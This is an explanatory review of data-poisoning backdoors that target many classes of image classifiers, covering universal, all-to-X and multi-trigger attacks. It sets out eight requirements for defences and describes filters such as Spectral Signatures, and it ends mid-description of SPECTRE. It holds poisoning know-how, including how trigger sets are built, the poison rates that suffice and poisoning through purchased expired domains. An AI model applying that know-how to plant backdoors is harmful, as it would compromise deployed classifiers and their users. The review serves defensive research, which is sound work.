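# Removing backdoors that target many classes: what a defence needs and which methods could be adapted

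## Backdoors that target many classes

An image classifier is a program that sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes. The list may be short (stop sign, speed-limit sign, warning sign) or long, like the thousand kinds of animal and object in ImageNet-1K, a standard test collection of about 1.3 million labelled photographs. Modern classifiers are neural networks, which contain millions of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, an algorithm compares the network's output for each image with the image's label and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. The network learns to use whatever in the images predicts the label, without being given a description of any class, so anyone who can alter some of the images can influence what it learns.

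Data poisoning means altering part of the training data so that the trained model misbehaves. Suppose an attacker adds the same small pattern to some training images and labels all of them "speed limit". The pattern predicts that label perfectly, so the network learns to rely on it. This creates a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when an input contains the pattern, called the trigger. The network works as well on ordinary images as it would have without the poisoning, so its owner has little reason to suspect anything.

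Most research on backdoors, and most defences against them, deal with a trigger that leads to one target class. *Universal Backdoor Attacks* (Schneider, Lukas and Kerschbaum, 2023) showed that an attacker who alters only about 0.16% of the training images can choose almost any of the thousand ImageNet classes and make the model assign an image to it.

### A backdoor with one target

The classic single-target example comes from *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which attacked a network that finds and classifies road signs. The network was trained on 8,612 images of US signs in three groups. To poison it, Gu and colleagues copied the training images of stop signs, pasted a yellow square the size of a Post-it note onto each sign, and labelled the copies as speed-limit signs. The trained network then classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. On ordinary signs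 it scored 89.3% on average, against 90.0% for a network trained on clean data. Gu and colleagues also stuck a Post-it note on a real stop sign and photographed it, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

Those percentages are the two standard measures in backdoor studies. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test images that the model classifies as the attacker intends, here 90.3%. Clean accuracy is accuracy on ordinary test images, here 89.3%. A routine check before deployment measures only clean accuracy, and a loss of 0.7 points is unlikely to raise concern. When a backdoor has many targets, ASR usually means the average over all target classes, which can hide large differences between classes, as the ImageNet figures below show.

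Papers on defences often refer to an image's representation. This is the vector, or list of numbers, that the network's second-to-last layer produces and the final layer uses to work out the class. Images of similar things tend to have similar representations, so the representations of cats are close to those of dogs and far from those of trucks. A trigger also leaves traces inside the network. Gu and colleagues found groups of neurons in a late layer of their road-sign networks that became active only when the trigger was in the picture. Many defences search for traces of this sort.

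### What the attacker and the defender control

Gu and colleagues considered a customer who pays a dishonest supplier to train a network, or downloads a trained one from them. The supplier is the attacker and controls all of the training. In the threat model for a universal backdoor, the attacker has much less control. He can read the training set, choose some of its examples, and change their images and labels. He can then do nothing more until the model is in use, when he can submit images with triggers. He does not see the victim's model, choose its architecture or decide how long to train it.

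The defender trains the model, and so controls everything from the moment the data arrive. Alex, Siddiqui and colleagues (2024), in *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks*, describe the typical case as an organisation whose own training code is sound but whose dataset comes from outside and is too big to check by hand. The defender can act on the data before training, on the training procedure, on the finished model, or on the images that come in afterwards. Most studies also assume the defender has a trusted clean set, a small number of examples that somebody has checked. Alex and colleagues allow 250 examples, while Schneider and colleagues gave the defences they tried 1% of ImageNet-1K, roughly 12,800. Since a person has to look at every example, a defence that needs the larger set requires about 50 times as much checking.

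Schneider and colleagues poisoned only models trained from scratch. They left open how well the attack would work against a large pre-trained model that is fine-tuned (trained further, usually briefly) on poisoned data.

### Kinds of multi-class backdoor

The term "multi-class backdoor" covers several kinds of attack that have little in common except that they target many classes. They differ in how many triggers they use, what determines the target class, and whether the triggers are related. A defence that works against one kind can fail against another.

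The simplest kind uses a separate, unrelated trigger for each target class. Early versions, often called One-to-N attacks, targeted only a few classes. *SFIBA* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes two such attacks by Xue and co-workers. One varied the strength of a single patch, so that a faint patch selected one class and a strong patch another. The other hid triggers in the image's red, green and blue channels, with one target class per channel. *Imperceptible and Multi-channel Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes a design in which one image can set off different backdoors depending on which channel carries the trigger. In *M-to-N Backdoor Paradigm* (2022), each of N target classes has M triggers, any one of which activates it. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping*, regard One-to-N as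 essentially several single-target attacks combined, and note that some single-target defences therefore still work against it.

An all-to-X attack uses only one trigger, and the image's true class determines the target. The attacker divides the classes into X groups and gives each group its own target. With X = 2 on a set of animals and vehicles, triggered animals might all become "truck" and triggered vehicles all become "frog". If every class has its own target, the attack is all-to-all. All-to-all attacks date from the start of the field, when Gu and colleagues trained a network to read a triggered handwritten digit as the next digit up, with an error of only 0.56% against the attacker's labels. In any all-to-X attack, the attacker gives up some freedom, because the trigger can send images of a given class to only one wrong class.

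All-to-X attacks are also harder to plant, because the network has to recognise both the trigger and the kind of object underneath it. Wang and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes. At a poison rate (the share of training examples the attacker has altered) of 0.2%, ASR was 87.8% with one target, 50.7% with five and 43.8% with ten. They then grouped similar classes and assigned each group a distant target, which raised ASR by up to 28%. The low success of earlier versions had been one reason for defenders to ignore all-to-X attacks. That reason is weaker now, especially because established defences that stopped the single-target version mostly failed once there were several targets.

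*Marksman Backdoor* (Doan, Lao and Li, 2022) replaces fixed triggers with a trigger generator, a second network that the attacker trains. The generator takes an image and any class the attacker chooses, and returns the image with a faint change that makes the backdoored model assign it to that class. The change differs from image to image. With a poison rate of 10%, the attack success rate (ASR) was at least 99.7% on all four datasets tested, the largest of which, TinyImageNet, has 200 classes.

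Marksman trains the generator and the classifier together, which puts it in the dishonest-supplier setting. At least on small problems, the attack also works through poisoned data alone, so it is relevant to a defender who does his own training. Doan and colleagues froze a finished generator and used it only to produce poisoned data for a fresh classifier. ASR stayed at 99.1% or higher on CIFAR-10 and on GTSRB, a set of 43 kinds of German road sign, even when the new classifier had a different architecture.

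In a simultaneous attack, one training set contains several separate backdoors, perhaps from attackers who are unaware of each other. Alex and colleagues argue that any data scraped from the internet is vulnerable to this. The triggers may be of different types, and the targets follow no common plan.

### The universal backdoor

The obvious way to target all 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1K is to mount a separate single-target attack for each one. Such attacks commonly poison hundreds of images each, so Schneider and colleagues estimate that the attacker would have to poison over 10% of the training set, which someone would probably notice.

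The attack gets round this by giving related classes related triggers. The attackers use an openly available classifier as a stand-in for the victim's model and look at where it places each class in its representation space. They then compose every trigger from the same 30 elements, so that classes that lie close together share more of them. The triggers for two breeds of dog, for example, have more in common than those for a dog and a lorry. A network trained on these images has only 30 elements to learn, and it learns about them from every poisoned image, whatever the label. The important point for a defender is that two poisoned images may be enough to backdoor a class, because the model may have been trained on each element of the trigger hundreds of times under other labels.

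In the main experiments, the trigger was a plainly visible black-and-white grid in the corner of the picture, covering 3.8% of it. For comparison, Schneider and colleagues gave each class a random grid of coloured squares, with the same size and position but no relation between classes. The table compares the two. The numbers of images per class, and the poison rates in the last three rows, were calculated from the totals by division.

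| Training set | Poisoned images | Poison rate | Per class | ASR, universal backdoor | ASR, unrelated triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K | 2,000 | 0.16% | 2 | 80.1% | 0.1% |
| ImageNet-1K | 5,000 | 0.39% | 5 | 95.5% | 2.1% |
| ImageNet-1K | 8,000 | 0.62% | 8 | 95.7% | 100% |
| 2,000 classes | 12,000 | 0.40% | 6 | 99.73% | 99.98% |
| 4,000 classes | 12,000 | 0.22% | 3 | 91.75% | 0.03% |
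| 6,000 classes | 12,000 | 0.15% | 2 | 47.31% | 0.02% |

The backdoor could not be detected from clean accuracy. The model trained with 2,000 poisoned images scored 68.94% on ordinary ImageNet-1K images, and a model trained on clean data scored 68.49%. A second type of trigger, coloured blocks blended faintly over the whole image, needed more poisoned images. Its attack success rate (ASR) was 0.4% with 2,000 images, 74.9% with 5,000 and 92.9% with 8,000, while the ASR for unrelated blended triggers never exceeded 0.1%.

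In their abstract, Schneider and colleagues describe controlling models with up to 6,000 classes while poisoning 0.15% of the data. Both numbers are correct, but the mean ASR in that run (bottom row) was 47.31%, so the attack failed more often than it worked. They also expect still larger datasets to need a smaller share of poison, but their runs do not show this. With the number of poisoned images held at 12,000, success fell as the dataset grew. The number of classes and the poison rate changed together, so one cannot tell which caused the drop.

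Unrelated triggers either work almost perfectly or not at all. Schneider and colleagues found that the network learns them only late in training, after about 70 passes through the data, when it begins to memorise individual examples. A defender who stops training early would avoid them. But the universal backdoor builds up gradually throughout training, so stopping early enough to avoid it would also reduce clean accuracy considerably.

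Still, at eight images per class the unrelated triggers reached 100% and beat the universal backdoor, whose 30 elements were too few to give all thousand classes distinguishable triggers. The total poison rate was 0.62%, far below the estimate of over 10%. The result is also hard to reconcile with that of Doan and colleagues, who tried separate patches for each class on TinyImageNet and got an ASR of 0.3% at a poison rate of 10%. Their ASR rose to 95.1% only at a poison rate of 50%, where clean accuracy had dropped by about five points. The two groups used different images, patches and training schedules, and an all-or-nothing effect may well depend on such details, so a defender should not assume that either result holds generally. But a defence that looks only for structure shared between triggers would leave a gap, because an attacker who can poison four times as many images may not need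 that structure.

The averages also conceal large differences between classes. With 2,000 poisoned images, the median class had an ASR of 98%, but the mean was about 81% and at least one class had an ASR of zero. With 5,000, the median was 100% and the lowest was still zero. The attack almost always succeeds for the typical class, but a minority of classes with much lower ASRs reduce the mean. If a defence lowers mean ASR by twenty points, the effect on individual classes could therefore take several quite different forms.

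### How poison in one class helps the attack on another

Schneider and colleagues call the effect behind these results inter-class poison transferability. Poison transfers between two disjoint groups of classes, A and B, if a rise in mean ASR over A causes a rise in mean ASR over B. There is no reason to expect transfer when the triggers are unrelated, and the researchers saw none.

To measure it, they divided the classes of ImageNet-1K into a group of 100 and a group of 900. Each of the 100 classes got exactly one poisoned image. As they added more poison to the other 900, the success rate on the 100 rose from negligible to over 70%, even though the poison in those 100 classes stayed the same.

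A follow-up experiment kept the total at 4,600 poisoned images but concentrated the extra poison in fewer classes. The attack success rate on the lightly poisoned group was 72.77% when the extra poison was spread over 90% of the classes, 70.45% with 60%, 71.78% with 30%, and 67.72% with 10%. In the 10% case, about a hundred classes held some 45 poisoned images each, while the lightly poisoned group consisted of a hundred other classes with one poisoned image each.

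On this evidence, checking only the most important classes does not protect them, at least if the check misses a single poisoned image, because an attacker can do most of the poisoning in other classes. For example, the owner of a road-sign classifier might check every image labelled "stop" but leave the images of advertising hoardings unchecked, and the attacker could poison mostly those. Methods that examine one class at a time have a related difficulty, since a class with one poisoned image has no cluster to find.

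Schneider and colleagues' evidence is narrower than their conclusion that a defender has to protect the whole dataset. They ran the test on one dataset, with the corner-grid trigger. Every class in the lightly poisoned group had one poisoned image, so the experiment does not show whether the attack would also work on a class with none. If it would not, perfect checking of a few classes would still be useful.

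### Later attacks on every class

The universal backdoor of 2023 uses visible triggers and labels that do not match the images, both of which might help a defender. Later attacks have removed each of these features. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *IU*, report a version with triggers invisible to the eye, with ASR of up to 91.3% and poison rates as low as 0.16%. Yin and colleagues confine the trigger for each class to its own small region of the image and make it hard to see. *FFCBA* (2025) describes an attack on all classes that leaves every label unchanged, so a person comparing images with labels would find nothing wrong.

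In Schneider and colleagues' universal backdoor, the attacker needs only a public classifier of similar accuracy to the victim's model. Yin and colleagues also write that the attack requires precise knowledge of the victim's model, which would make it much less of a worry, but Schneider and colleagues do not assume this. The misreading may come from the ImageNet-1K runs, where the public model and the victim were both ResNet-18, a common small network. In the runs with 2,000 or more classes, however, the public model was CLIP, which matches images with text, and the victim was a ResNet-101, which has a quite different architecture, so keeping the architecture secret would be poor protection.

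### Whether anyone could poison that much data

All of this assumes that an attacker can control 0.16% of a training set. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to gain such control. Many large image collections are published as lists of web addresses with captions or labels, and each user downloads the images separately. When a domain that hosts some of the images expires, anyone can buy it and serve different images to people who download the set later. Carlini and colleagues calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two collections of several hundred million captioned images.

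Schneider and colleagues cite this work for the claim that an attacker could poison more than 0.15% of such datasets, but that depends on the budget. Carlini and colleagues list the share an attacker could poison for $1,000, and it is above 0.16% for only three collections, all older sets of faces: VGG Face (at least 0.17%), PubFig (0.32%) and FaceScrub (0.61%). For the ten newer web-scale collections in the same list, it is between 0.01% and 0.12%. These are lower bounds, and a richer attacker could go further. Expired domains held 0.71% of the images in LAION-400M and 1.51% of those in COYO-700M, though not all of those domains were for sale. Planting a universal backdoor this way looks feasible for someone with money, but it would cost more than the $60 figure suggests.

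Someone who buys a domain can change its images but not their captions, which are fixed in the published list, whereas Schneider and colleagues let their attacker change both. Poisoning is still possible with fixed captions. Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 images in a local copy of LAION-400M (0.00025% of the dataset), choosing ones whose captions already suited their purpose, and the trained model misclassified the target image in 60% of cases. But causing one particular image to be misclassified is a more modest goal than creating a trigger that works on any image and for every class. An attacker building a universal backdoor would depend on which classes appear in the captions of images on purchasable domains.

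Carlini and colleagues also searched CC3M, a collection of about three million captioned images, and LAION-400M for signs that somebody had already done this, and found no case that looked malicious. They notified the maintainers of the ten datasets in their original study, and six of the datasets now use the integrity checks they recommended. The publisher provides a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of each file, and the user's software rejects any image that no longer matches its hash. Three datasets released in 2023, after the first version of the paper, still lacked hashes. A hash only shows that an image has not changed since the publisher hashed it, so it doesn't help if the image was already poisoned.

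### The call for new defences

Doan and colleagues ended their 2022 paper by calling for research on defences against attacks with many triggers and many targets. In a 2024 ICLR paper, Schneider and colleagues tried four established defences on their models and found that the backdoor largely survived all of them. They concluded that "new defenses designed to remove backdoors that target many classes" were needed.

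Removing a backdoor demands more than detecting one. Detection means finding out that a model or an example is poisoned, after which the defender can at least throw the model away. Removal means stopping the triggers from working while keeping the model useful. With a universal backdoor, the defender has to stop a thousand triggers at once, possibly without having seen any of them.

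## What a defence has to achieve

A defence has to cope with all the features that distinguish the attacks described above from single-target backdoors. The table turns these features into eight requirements. Some come directly from the papers on the attacks, and the others are inferences from the papers' measurements.

| No. | A defence should... | Because... | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | work for any number of target classes | the attacker may target one class, several or all | Inference from results of Wang and colleagues |
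| 2 | protect the whole dataset | poison in one class helps attacks on others | Schneider and colleagues |
| 3 | cope with one or two poisoned images per class | a universal backdoor needs no more | Inference from the same attack |
| 4 | need few trusted clean images | people have to check them by hand | Schneider and colleagues |
| 5 | have a cost that does not multiply with the number of classes | one attack can cover thousands of classes | Inference from cost formulas of Alex and colleagues |
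| 6 | remove the backdoor as well as detect it | retraining on the same data would restore it | Schneider and colleagues call for removal; the reason is an inference |
| 7 | preserve clean accuracy, including in rare classes | nearly all the data is clean, so mistakes fall on clean images | Alex and colleagues, for rare classes |
| 8 | work for any type of trigger | the attacker chooses the trigger | Schneider and colleagues |

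### Any number of target classes

The best evidence for the first requirement is a test of all-to-X attacks, where the image's true class decides the target. Wang and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with a 3-by-3-pixel white square on 5% of the training images. They varied the number of target classes from one to ten, tried six defences, and repeated each run five times.

Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL) and The Victim and the Beneficiary (V&B) treat images that the network learns unusually early as suspect. IBD-PSC amplifies some of the network's parameters, SCALE-UP amplifies the image's pixel values, and both look for images whose predicted class stays the same. For each class, Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest pattern that makes the network assign images to that class, and it flags any class whose pattern is unusually small. Fine-Pruning deletes parts of the network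 that stay inactive on clean images. The table gives the mean attack success rate (ASR) in per cent after each defence.

| Target classes | No defence | ABL | V&B | IBD-PSC | SCALE-UP | Neural Cleanse | Fine-Pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.4 | 2.0 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 12.1 | 6.0 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 89.2 | 86.0 | 4.6 | 5.9 | 46.6 | 90.3 | 79.3 |
| 5 | 87.6 | 78.4 | 58.9 | 43.0 | 53.9 | 86.0 | 71.5 |
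| 8 | 87.4 | 81.2 | 85.7 | 51.6 | 68.8 | 87.8 | 47.1 |
| 10 | 86.7 | 79.0 | 85.4 | 72.5 | 73.3 | 86.4 | 5.8 |

With one target, every defence brought ASR down to 12.1% or less. With two or more, ASR stayed above 70% in 14 of the 24 cases and fell below 20% in only three. Neural Cleanse made practically no difference in these cases. Some middling averages come from runs with very different outcomes. Fine-Pruning's average ASR of 47.1% with eight targets, for example, has a standard deviation of 40 points, so it must have worked in some runs and failed in others.

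In an appendix, Wang and colleagues examined why the defences failed. With one target, the pattern that Neural Cleanse found for the target class was much smaller than those for the other classes. With more targets, the patterns were all of similar size, so the method labelled the model clean. ABL and V&B depend on poisoned images having a low loss (the training error on an image) early in training, which was true only with one target. With ten, the poisoned images had a higher loss than the clean ones, because the network had to recognise the object before it could determine the trigger's target class.

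IBD-PSC failed because predictions on triggered images were no longer stable under amplification once there were several targets. Wang and colleagues take this to mean that the network had overfitted less to the trigger, and they apply the same explanation to SCALE-UP. Fine-Pruning relies on the backdoor having its own neurons, but in an all-to-X attack the network also needs the neurons that ordinarily recognise objects. That does not easily explain the last row of the table, where Fine-Pruning reduced ASR to 5.8% with all ten classes as targets. Fine-Pruning was also given 10,000 clean images, equal to a fifth of CIFAR-10's training set.

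IBD-PSC and SCALE-UP only detect poisoned inputs, so Wang and colleagues used each to pick out 1% of the training images and then applied ABL's unlearning step to those images. The figures for these two defences therefore measure each detector combined with ABL's unlearning.

The failures also depend on the poison rate. In a second set of runs at 0.2%, Wang and colleagues found that ABL held ASR between 0.7% and 3.9% whatever the number of targets. The attack still worked without a defence at this rate, where their improved version with five targets reached 73.0%, compared with 0.8% under ABL. At a poison rate of 0.4%, ASR after ABL ranged from 8.2% to 51.4%, and at 0.6% from 44.1% to 77.1%. ABL's better results at lower poison rates are hard to reconcile with the explanation from training loss, since less poison should make the trigger slower to learn. They are also a reason to try ABL on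 the universal backdoor, whose poison rate can be as low as 0.16%. Schneider and colleagues did not include ABL among their four defences.

The type of attack matters as well as the number of targets. When Wang and colleagues gave each target its own patch strength (a One-to-N attack), IBD-PSC kept ASR below 40% with two, five, eight and ten targets. Against the all-to-X attack, it did so only with two. A network can overfit to several separate triggers just as it does to one, and IBD-PSC can detect this overfitting.

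Neural Cleanse also fails against separate triggers. Alex and colleagues planted seven simultaneous attacks in CIFAR-10 and six in GTSRB, the German road-sign set, and the method left the average attack success rate unchanged at 81.1% and 89.2% respectively. They explain that when many classes are attacked, the typical class also has a small trigger pattern, so no class looks unusual. That is plausible for CIFAR-10, but six attacks can target at most six of the 43 classes in GTSRB, so the typical class would still be clean.

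More targets can make detection easier. *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (2026) includes a test in which all ten CIFAR-10 classes were targets. SODA, a detector that looks for outliers among the classes, scored 0.14 on Youden's J, where 1 is perfect detection and 0 is no better than guessing. The detector proposed in the paper scored 1.00, up from 0.86 for models with at most one backdoor. This suggests that the difficulty comes from comparing classes with one another, and that a defence that compares them with a different standard may avoid it.

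### Every class, and single images within it

Some existing methods are designed in a way that cannot meet the second requirement, protecting the whole dataset. Schneider and colleagues point out that SPECTRE, a filter for training data, removes examples from only one class, so it could remove at most 0.1% of the poisoned images from a universal backdoor on ImageNet-1K.

The effect of poison transfers between classes, which should also help the defender, although this is an inference. If poisoning 900 classes raises ASR on the other 100, removing that poison should lower ASR on those 100 again. A filter that works on most classes would then partly protect the classes where it fails. But the attack also succeeded when most of the poison was in a tenth of the classes, so a filter known to fail on certain classes would be risky.

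Filters that examine each class separately have the most trouble meeting the third requirement. One of them, Spectral Signatures, discards the most unusual 15% of the data in the version that Alex and colleagues tested. An ImageNet-1K class has about 1,280 training images, so applying this filter to each class would discard about 190 images to catch two poisoned ones. It might still miss those two, because they have so little influence on the statistics of the class.

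A defence may work better if it pools the classes. All the triggers of a universal backdoor share the same 30 elements, so a method that searched the whole dataset for shared features would have far more examples to learn from. Pooling would not help against unrelated triggers.

### How complete a filter has to be

Suppose an attacker poisons 8,000 images in ImageNet-1K and a filter removes 75% of them, leaving 2,000. Schneider and colleagues measured an ASR of 95.7% with 8,000 poisoned images and 80.1% with 2,000, so the filter would lower ASR by less than 16 points.

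The example assumes that the missed images behave like a fresh random set of 2,000, two for each class. In practice a filter would probably miss the least conspicuous triggers, which may also be the hardest for the network to learn, in which case ASR would be lower. The filter might also remove all the poison from some classes and none from others, and it would certainly discard some clean images.

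The same 75% filter would work well against other attacks. For blended triggers, ASR was 92.9% with 8,000 poisoned images and 0.4% with 2,000. For unrelated corner patches, it was 100% with 8,000 and 2.1% with 5,000, so removing three in eight poisoned images would be enough. A developer who tested only on those attacks could easily conclude that the filter is good enough.

A filter that catches a share *c* of *N* poisoned images leaves *N*(1 − *c*). To leave fewer than 2,000, it has to catch more than 60% of 5,000 poisoned images, 75% of 8,000, or 90% of 20,000. Even 20,000 is only 1.6% of ImageNet-1K, so an attacker has room to compensate for a better filter by poisoning more images. The attack already worked with 2,000 poisoned images, the smallest number in Schneider and colleagues' main experiments, so 2,000 is not a safe level.

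Some measured catch rates are lower than in this example. STRIP flags an image if its predicted class stays the same after the image is blended with other pictures. When Schneider and colleagues let it wrongly flag 10% of clean images, it missed 39% of images with patch triggers and 68% of those with blended triggers. A miss rate of 39% would leave 3,120 of the 8,000 poisoned images.

Other filters remove more of the poisoned images, but a high overall removal rate can be misleading because individual attacks may still succeed. BaDLoss, a defence by Alex and colleagues, removed 95.1% of the poisoned images in the six simultaneous attacks on GTSRB. The average attack success rate fell to 10.3%, but one attack, whose trigger alters the image's frequency pattern, still succeeded 49.3% of the time.

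### Trusted images and computing time

A defence that needs a large trusted clean set is of little use for a large dataset. Schneider and colleagues measured how many clean images fine-tuning needs to remove a universal backdoor planted with 2,000 poisoned images while reducing clean accuracy by at most 2%. With 1% of ImageNet-1K, about 12,800 images, the attack success rate fell only from 80.1% to 70.3%. Removing the backdoor completely took about 40% of the dataset, or 512,466 images.

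If checking an image takes five seconds, one person could check the smaller set in about 18 hours and the larger set in about 710 hours, or four months of full-time work. A defender with half a million trusted images might do better to discard the rest and train a new model on the trusted ones.

Expressing the requirement as a percentage can also be misleading. One percent of the 6,000-class dataset is over 78,000 images, which Schneider and colleagues note is more than the whole of CIFAR-100 or GTSRB. The number of images someone has to inspect is a better measure. BaDLoss uses 250 images, which is only one for every four classes on ImageNet-1K.

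The trusted images also have to be clean, which is hard to ensure. At a poison rate of 0.16%, a random sample of 12,800 images contains about 20 poisoned ones. A person would notice a black-and-white grid in the corner, but not the invisible triggers of Lin and colleagues, and in a clean-label attack such as *FFCBA* the labels would look right too. A defender should take trusted images from a separate source if possible, or choose a method that tolerates a few poisoned images among them.

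Methods that search for a trigger class by class can take too long when there are many classes. Alex and colleagues estimate the computing time of Neural Cleanse as *E* × (number of classes) × (passes per class), where *E* is the time for one training pass through the dataset. In their experiments, each class needed about 20 passes. The last row of the table extrapolates this estimate to ImageNet-1K and compares it with the 90 passes that Schneider and colleagues used to train their models.

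| Dataset | Classes | Passes for trigger search | Passes to train the model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 200 | 100 | 2 |
| GTSRB | 43 | 860 | 100 | 8.6 |
| ImageNet-1K | 1,000 | 20,000 | 90 | 222 |

On ImageNet-1K, the search would take over 200 times as much computation as training the model. Even on datasets with 100 and 200 classes, Neural Cleanse needed so much computation that Wang and colleagues limited their second comparison of defences to CIFAR-10.

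Schneider and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse on ImageNet-1K, but with only 200 training steps per class and 128 images per step. That is about 2% of a pass through the training set for each class, or about 20 passes in total. ASR fell from 80.1% to 70.1%. They attribute the poor result to the search for outlier classes, but the small number of training steps may have contributed.

A defence's compute can grow with the number of classes if each class adds very little. A practical limit would be a small multiple of the compute for one training run at the full number of classes. Several methods already meet this limit. Alex and colleagues estimate that Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering (which looks for two separate groups of representations within a class) need little more compute than retraining the model once. BaDLoss adds 30% of a training run before the retraining.

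### Removal without ruining the model

Detection alone is of limited use to a defender who trained the model on scraped data, because retraining on the same data would produce the same backdoor. The defender also needs to know which images to leave out or how to repair the model. Alex and colleagues left one detector out of their comparison because it could detect a backdoor but not remove it, even though earlier researchers had tested it on several simultaneous attacks.

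Removal also has to cover all the targets. If a defence stops the triggers for 900 classes out of 1,000, mean ASR may fall to about 10%, but the attacker can still target any of the remaining 100 classes.

Existing removal methods fall far short of this. Lin and colleagues tried fine-tuning, Fine-Pruning and Neural Attention Distillation on their invisible universal backdoor, using 1% of ImageNet-1K as trusted data. Most reductions in attack success rate (ASR) were below five percentage points. Fine-tuning lowered ASR by 7.7 points to 65.3% at a poison rate of 0.16%, and by 3.9 points to 81.9% at a poison rate of 0.39%.

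A defence can always lower ASR by damaging the model, so ASR has to be judged together with clean accuracy. In the simultaneous attacks on CIFAR-10, Causal Backdoor Defense reduced average ASR to 15.1%, the second-best result that Alex and colleagues obtained. But it also reduced clean accuracy from 91.8% to 70.8%, a loss few users would accept.

Schneider and colleagues and Lin and colleagues both limited the loss of clean accuracy to 2%. Schneider and colleagues found that the backdoor weakened roughly linearly as they allowed fine-tuning to lose more accuracy, so the choice of limit affects the result. On ImageNet-1K with five simultaneous attacks, BaDLoss lowered average ASR from 88.6% to 15.6%, but clean accuracy fell from 58.0% to 54.5%. This loss exceeds the 2% limit, so BaDLoss's ASR is not directly comparable with theirs.

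A defence can also seriously damage rare classes while average accuracy stays high. BaDLoss discards the 40% of training images whose loss during training differs most from that of the trusted images. Alex and colleagues suspected that clean images from small classes would often look unusual by this measure, and tested this on GTSRB. The method discarded 25.5% of the clean images in the largest tenth of classes, which had 1,298 images each on average, and 52.5% in the smallest tenth, which had an average of 140, leaving only about 67 images per class. Overall clean accuracy was still 94.8%, down from 97.1%. They suggest including some trusted images from every class, but did not test whether this helps.

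A failure on one class is even harder to see in an average over a thousand classes. Schneider and colleagues' model classified about 69% of ordinary ImageNet-1K images correctly. If a defence made it fail completely on one typical class, average accuracy would drop by only 0.07 percentage points. The model could fail on nearly 30 such classes and stay within a limit of two percentage points. The clean-accuracy requirement should therefore include a limit for each class, or at least for the worst-affected ones.

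### Any type of trigger

An attacker can build the 30 elements of a universal backdoor's triggers from any kind of pattern. Schneider and colleagues concede that a filter might detect their visible patches, but argue that an attacker could then switch to another kind of pattern. Less detectable triggers generally need more poisoned images to work equally well, so a defence that forces the attacker to use them still has some value, particularly if he controls only a small part of the data.

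Frequency Analysis shows the danger of relying on known triggers. It trains a classifier on a fixed set of artificial patterns to recognise poisoned images by their frequencies. When Alex and colleagues tested it against the six simultaneous attacks on GTSRB, it cut the ASR of a blended random-noise trigger from 99.7% to 0.8%. The other five attacks still had ASRs between 54% and 100%, so a developer who tested only the random-noise trigger would have wrongly concluded that the defence worked.

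Besides changing the trigger's appearance, an attacker can leave the poisoned samples' labels correct or let an input's true class determine the target class. Each of these choices removes a clue that some defences need. The defender has to choose a method before knowing which kind of attack was used, so good results on one kind are not enough.

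## Finding poisoned training images with robust statistics

A defender can train a model on suspect data, use that model to find the poisoned images, delete them and train again. The first model will learn the backdoor, and to do so it has to represent the trigger. If the trigger is a yellow square, a stop sign with that square and the label "speed limit" should therefore have a somewhat different representation from a genuine speed-limit sign. The filters in this section look for such differences and don't need a trusted set of clean images.

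### Estimating a mean and covariance from corrupted data

Robust statistics is the study of estimates that stay accurate when some of the data are wrong. If one of 100 adults in a survey gives a height of 100 metres, the mean height rises by almost a metre, but the median barely moves. Representations are harder to deal with because each one consists of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Every number in a poisoned image's representation can be ordinary on its own, even if the combination is unusual. The covariance matrix describes how the numbers vary together, which gives the variance of the data in every direction, including directions that mix several numbers.

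Poison distorts the covariance as well as the mean, and a filter can exploit this. Suppose that a share ε of the images in a class is poisoned, and that the mean representations of the clean and poisoned images lie a distance D apart. Along the line through the two means, the variance of the whole class is

(1 − ε)c + εp + ε(1 − ε)D²

where c and p are the variances of the clean and the poisoned images along that line. The last term is extra variance that exists only because the two groups have different means. With 500 poisoned images among 5,500, it equals 0.083D². If both groups vary equally, poisoned images 3.5 standard deviations from the clean mean are enough to double the variance in that direction.

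### Spectral Signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, turned this into a filter. It treats each class separately:

1. Compute the mean μ of the class's representations and subtract it from each of them.
2. Find the direction v in which the centred representations vary most. This is the top singular vector of the matrix that has one centred representation per row.
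3. Give each image, with representation h, the score ((h − μ) · v)², its squared distance from the mean along v.
4. Delete the images with the highest scores. The number to delete is 1.5 times the largest number of poisoned images that the defender thinks the class could contain.

The defender then trains a new model on the remaining images. Tran and colleagues proved that if neither group has a standard deviation above σ in any direction, and D² is at least 6σ²/ε, then some score cutoff has less than a fraction ε of the clean images above it and less than a fraction ε of the poisoned images below it.

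They tested the filter on CIFAR-10, where each class has 5,000 training images. They added 250 or 500 mislabelled images to one class, each marked with a pixel or a small shape. In nine of the 16 runs in their main results, the filter removed all the poison. After retraining, the attack success rate (ASR) was always within one percentage point of the rate at which a clean network made the same mistake.

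In the worst run, 57 of 250 poisoned images remained, but ASR fell from 74.2% to 2.0% because 57 images were too few to plant that backdoor. A filter for a universal backdoor must leave far fewer poisoned images in each class, since the attack can work with two per class.

### Activation Clustering

Activation Clustering, which Chen and co-workers proposed in 2018, also treats each class separately. It projects the centred representations onto a few directions of high variance and divides them into two groups with 2-means, an algorithm for minimising the total squared distance between points and their group's mean. The defender then uses one of several rules to decide whether either group is poisoned. The method assumes that the clean images form one group and the poisoned images the other.

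### SPECTRE

Spectral Signatures fails when a class's ordinary variation is larger than the variation caused by the poison. The top direction might then reflect the background or the angle of the photograph, and the scores would single out clean images. Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *SPECTRE*, found that this happened in most of the attacks they tried. Their filter first rescales the data so that ordinary variation is equal in all directions:

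1. Project the class's centred representations onto the k directions in which they vary most. Hayase and colleagues had 4,096 numbers per representation and only 5,000 clean images per class, too few to estimate a full covariance matrix.
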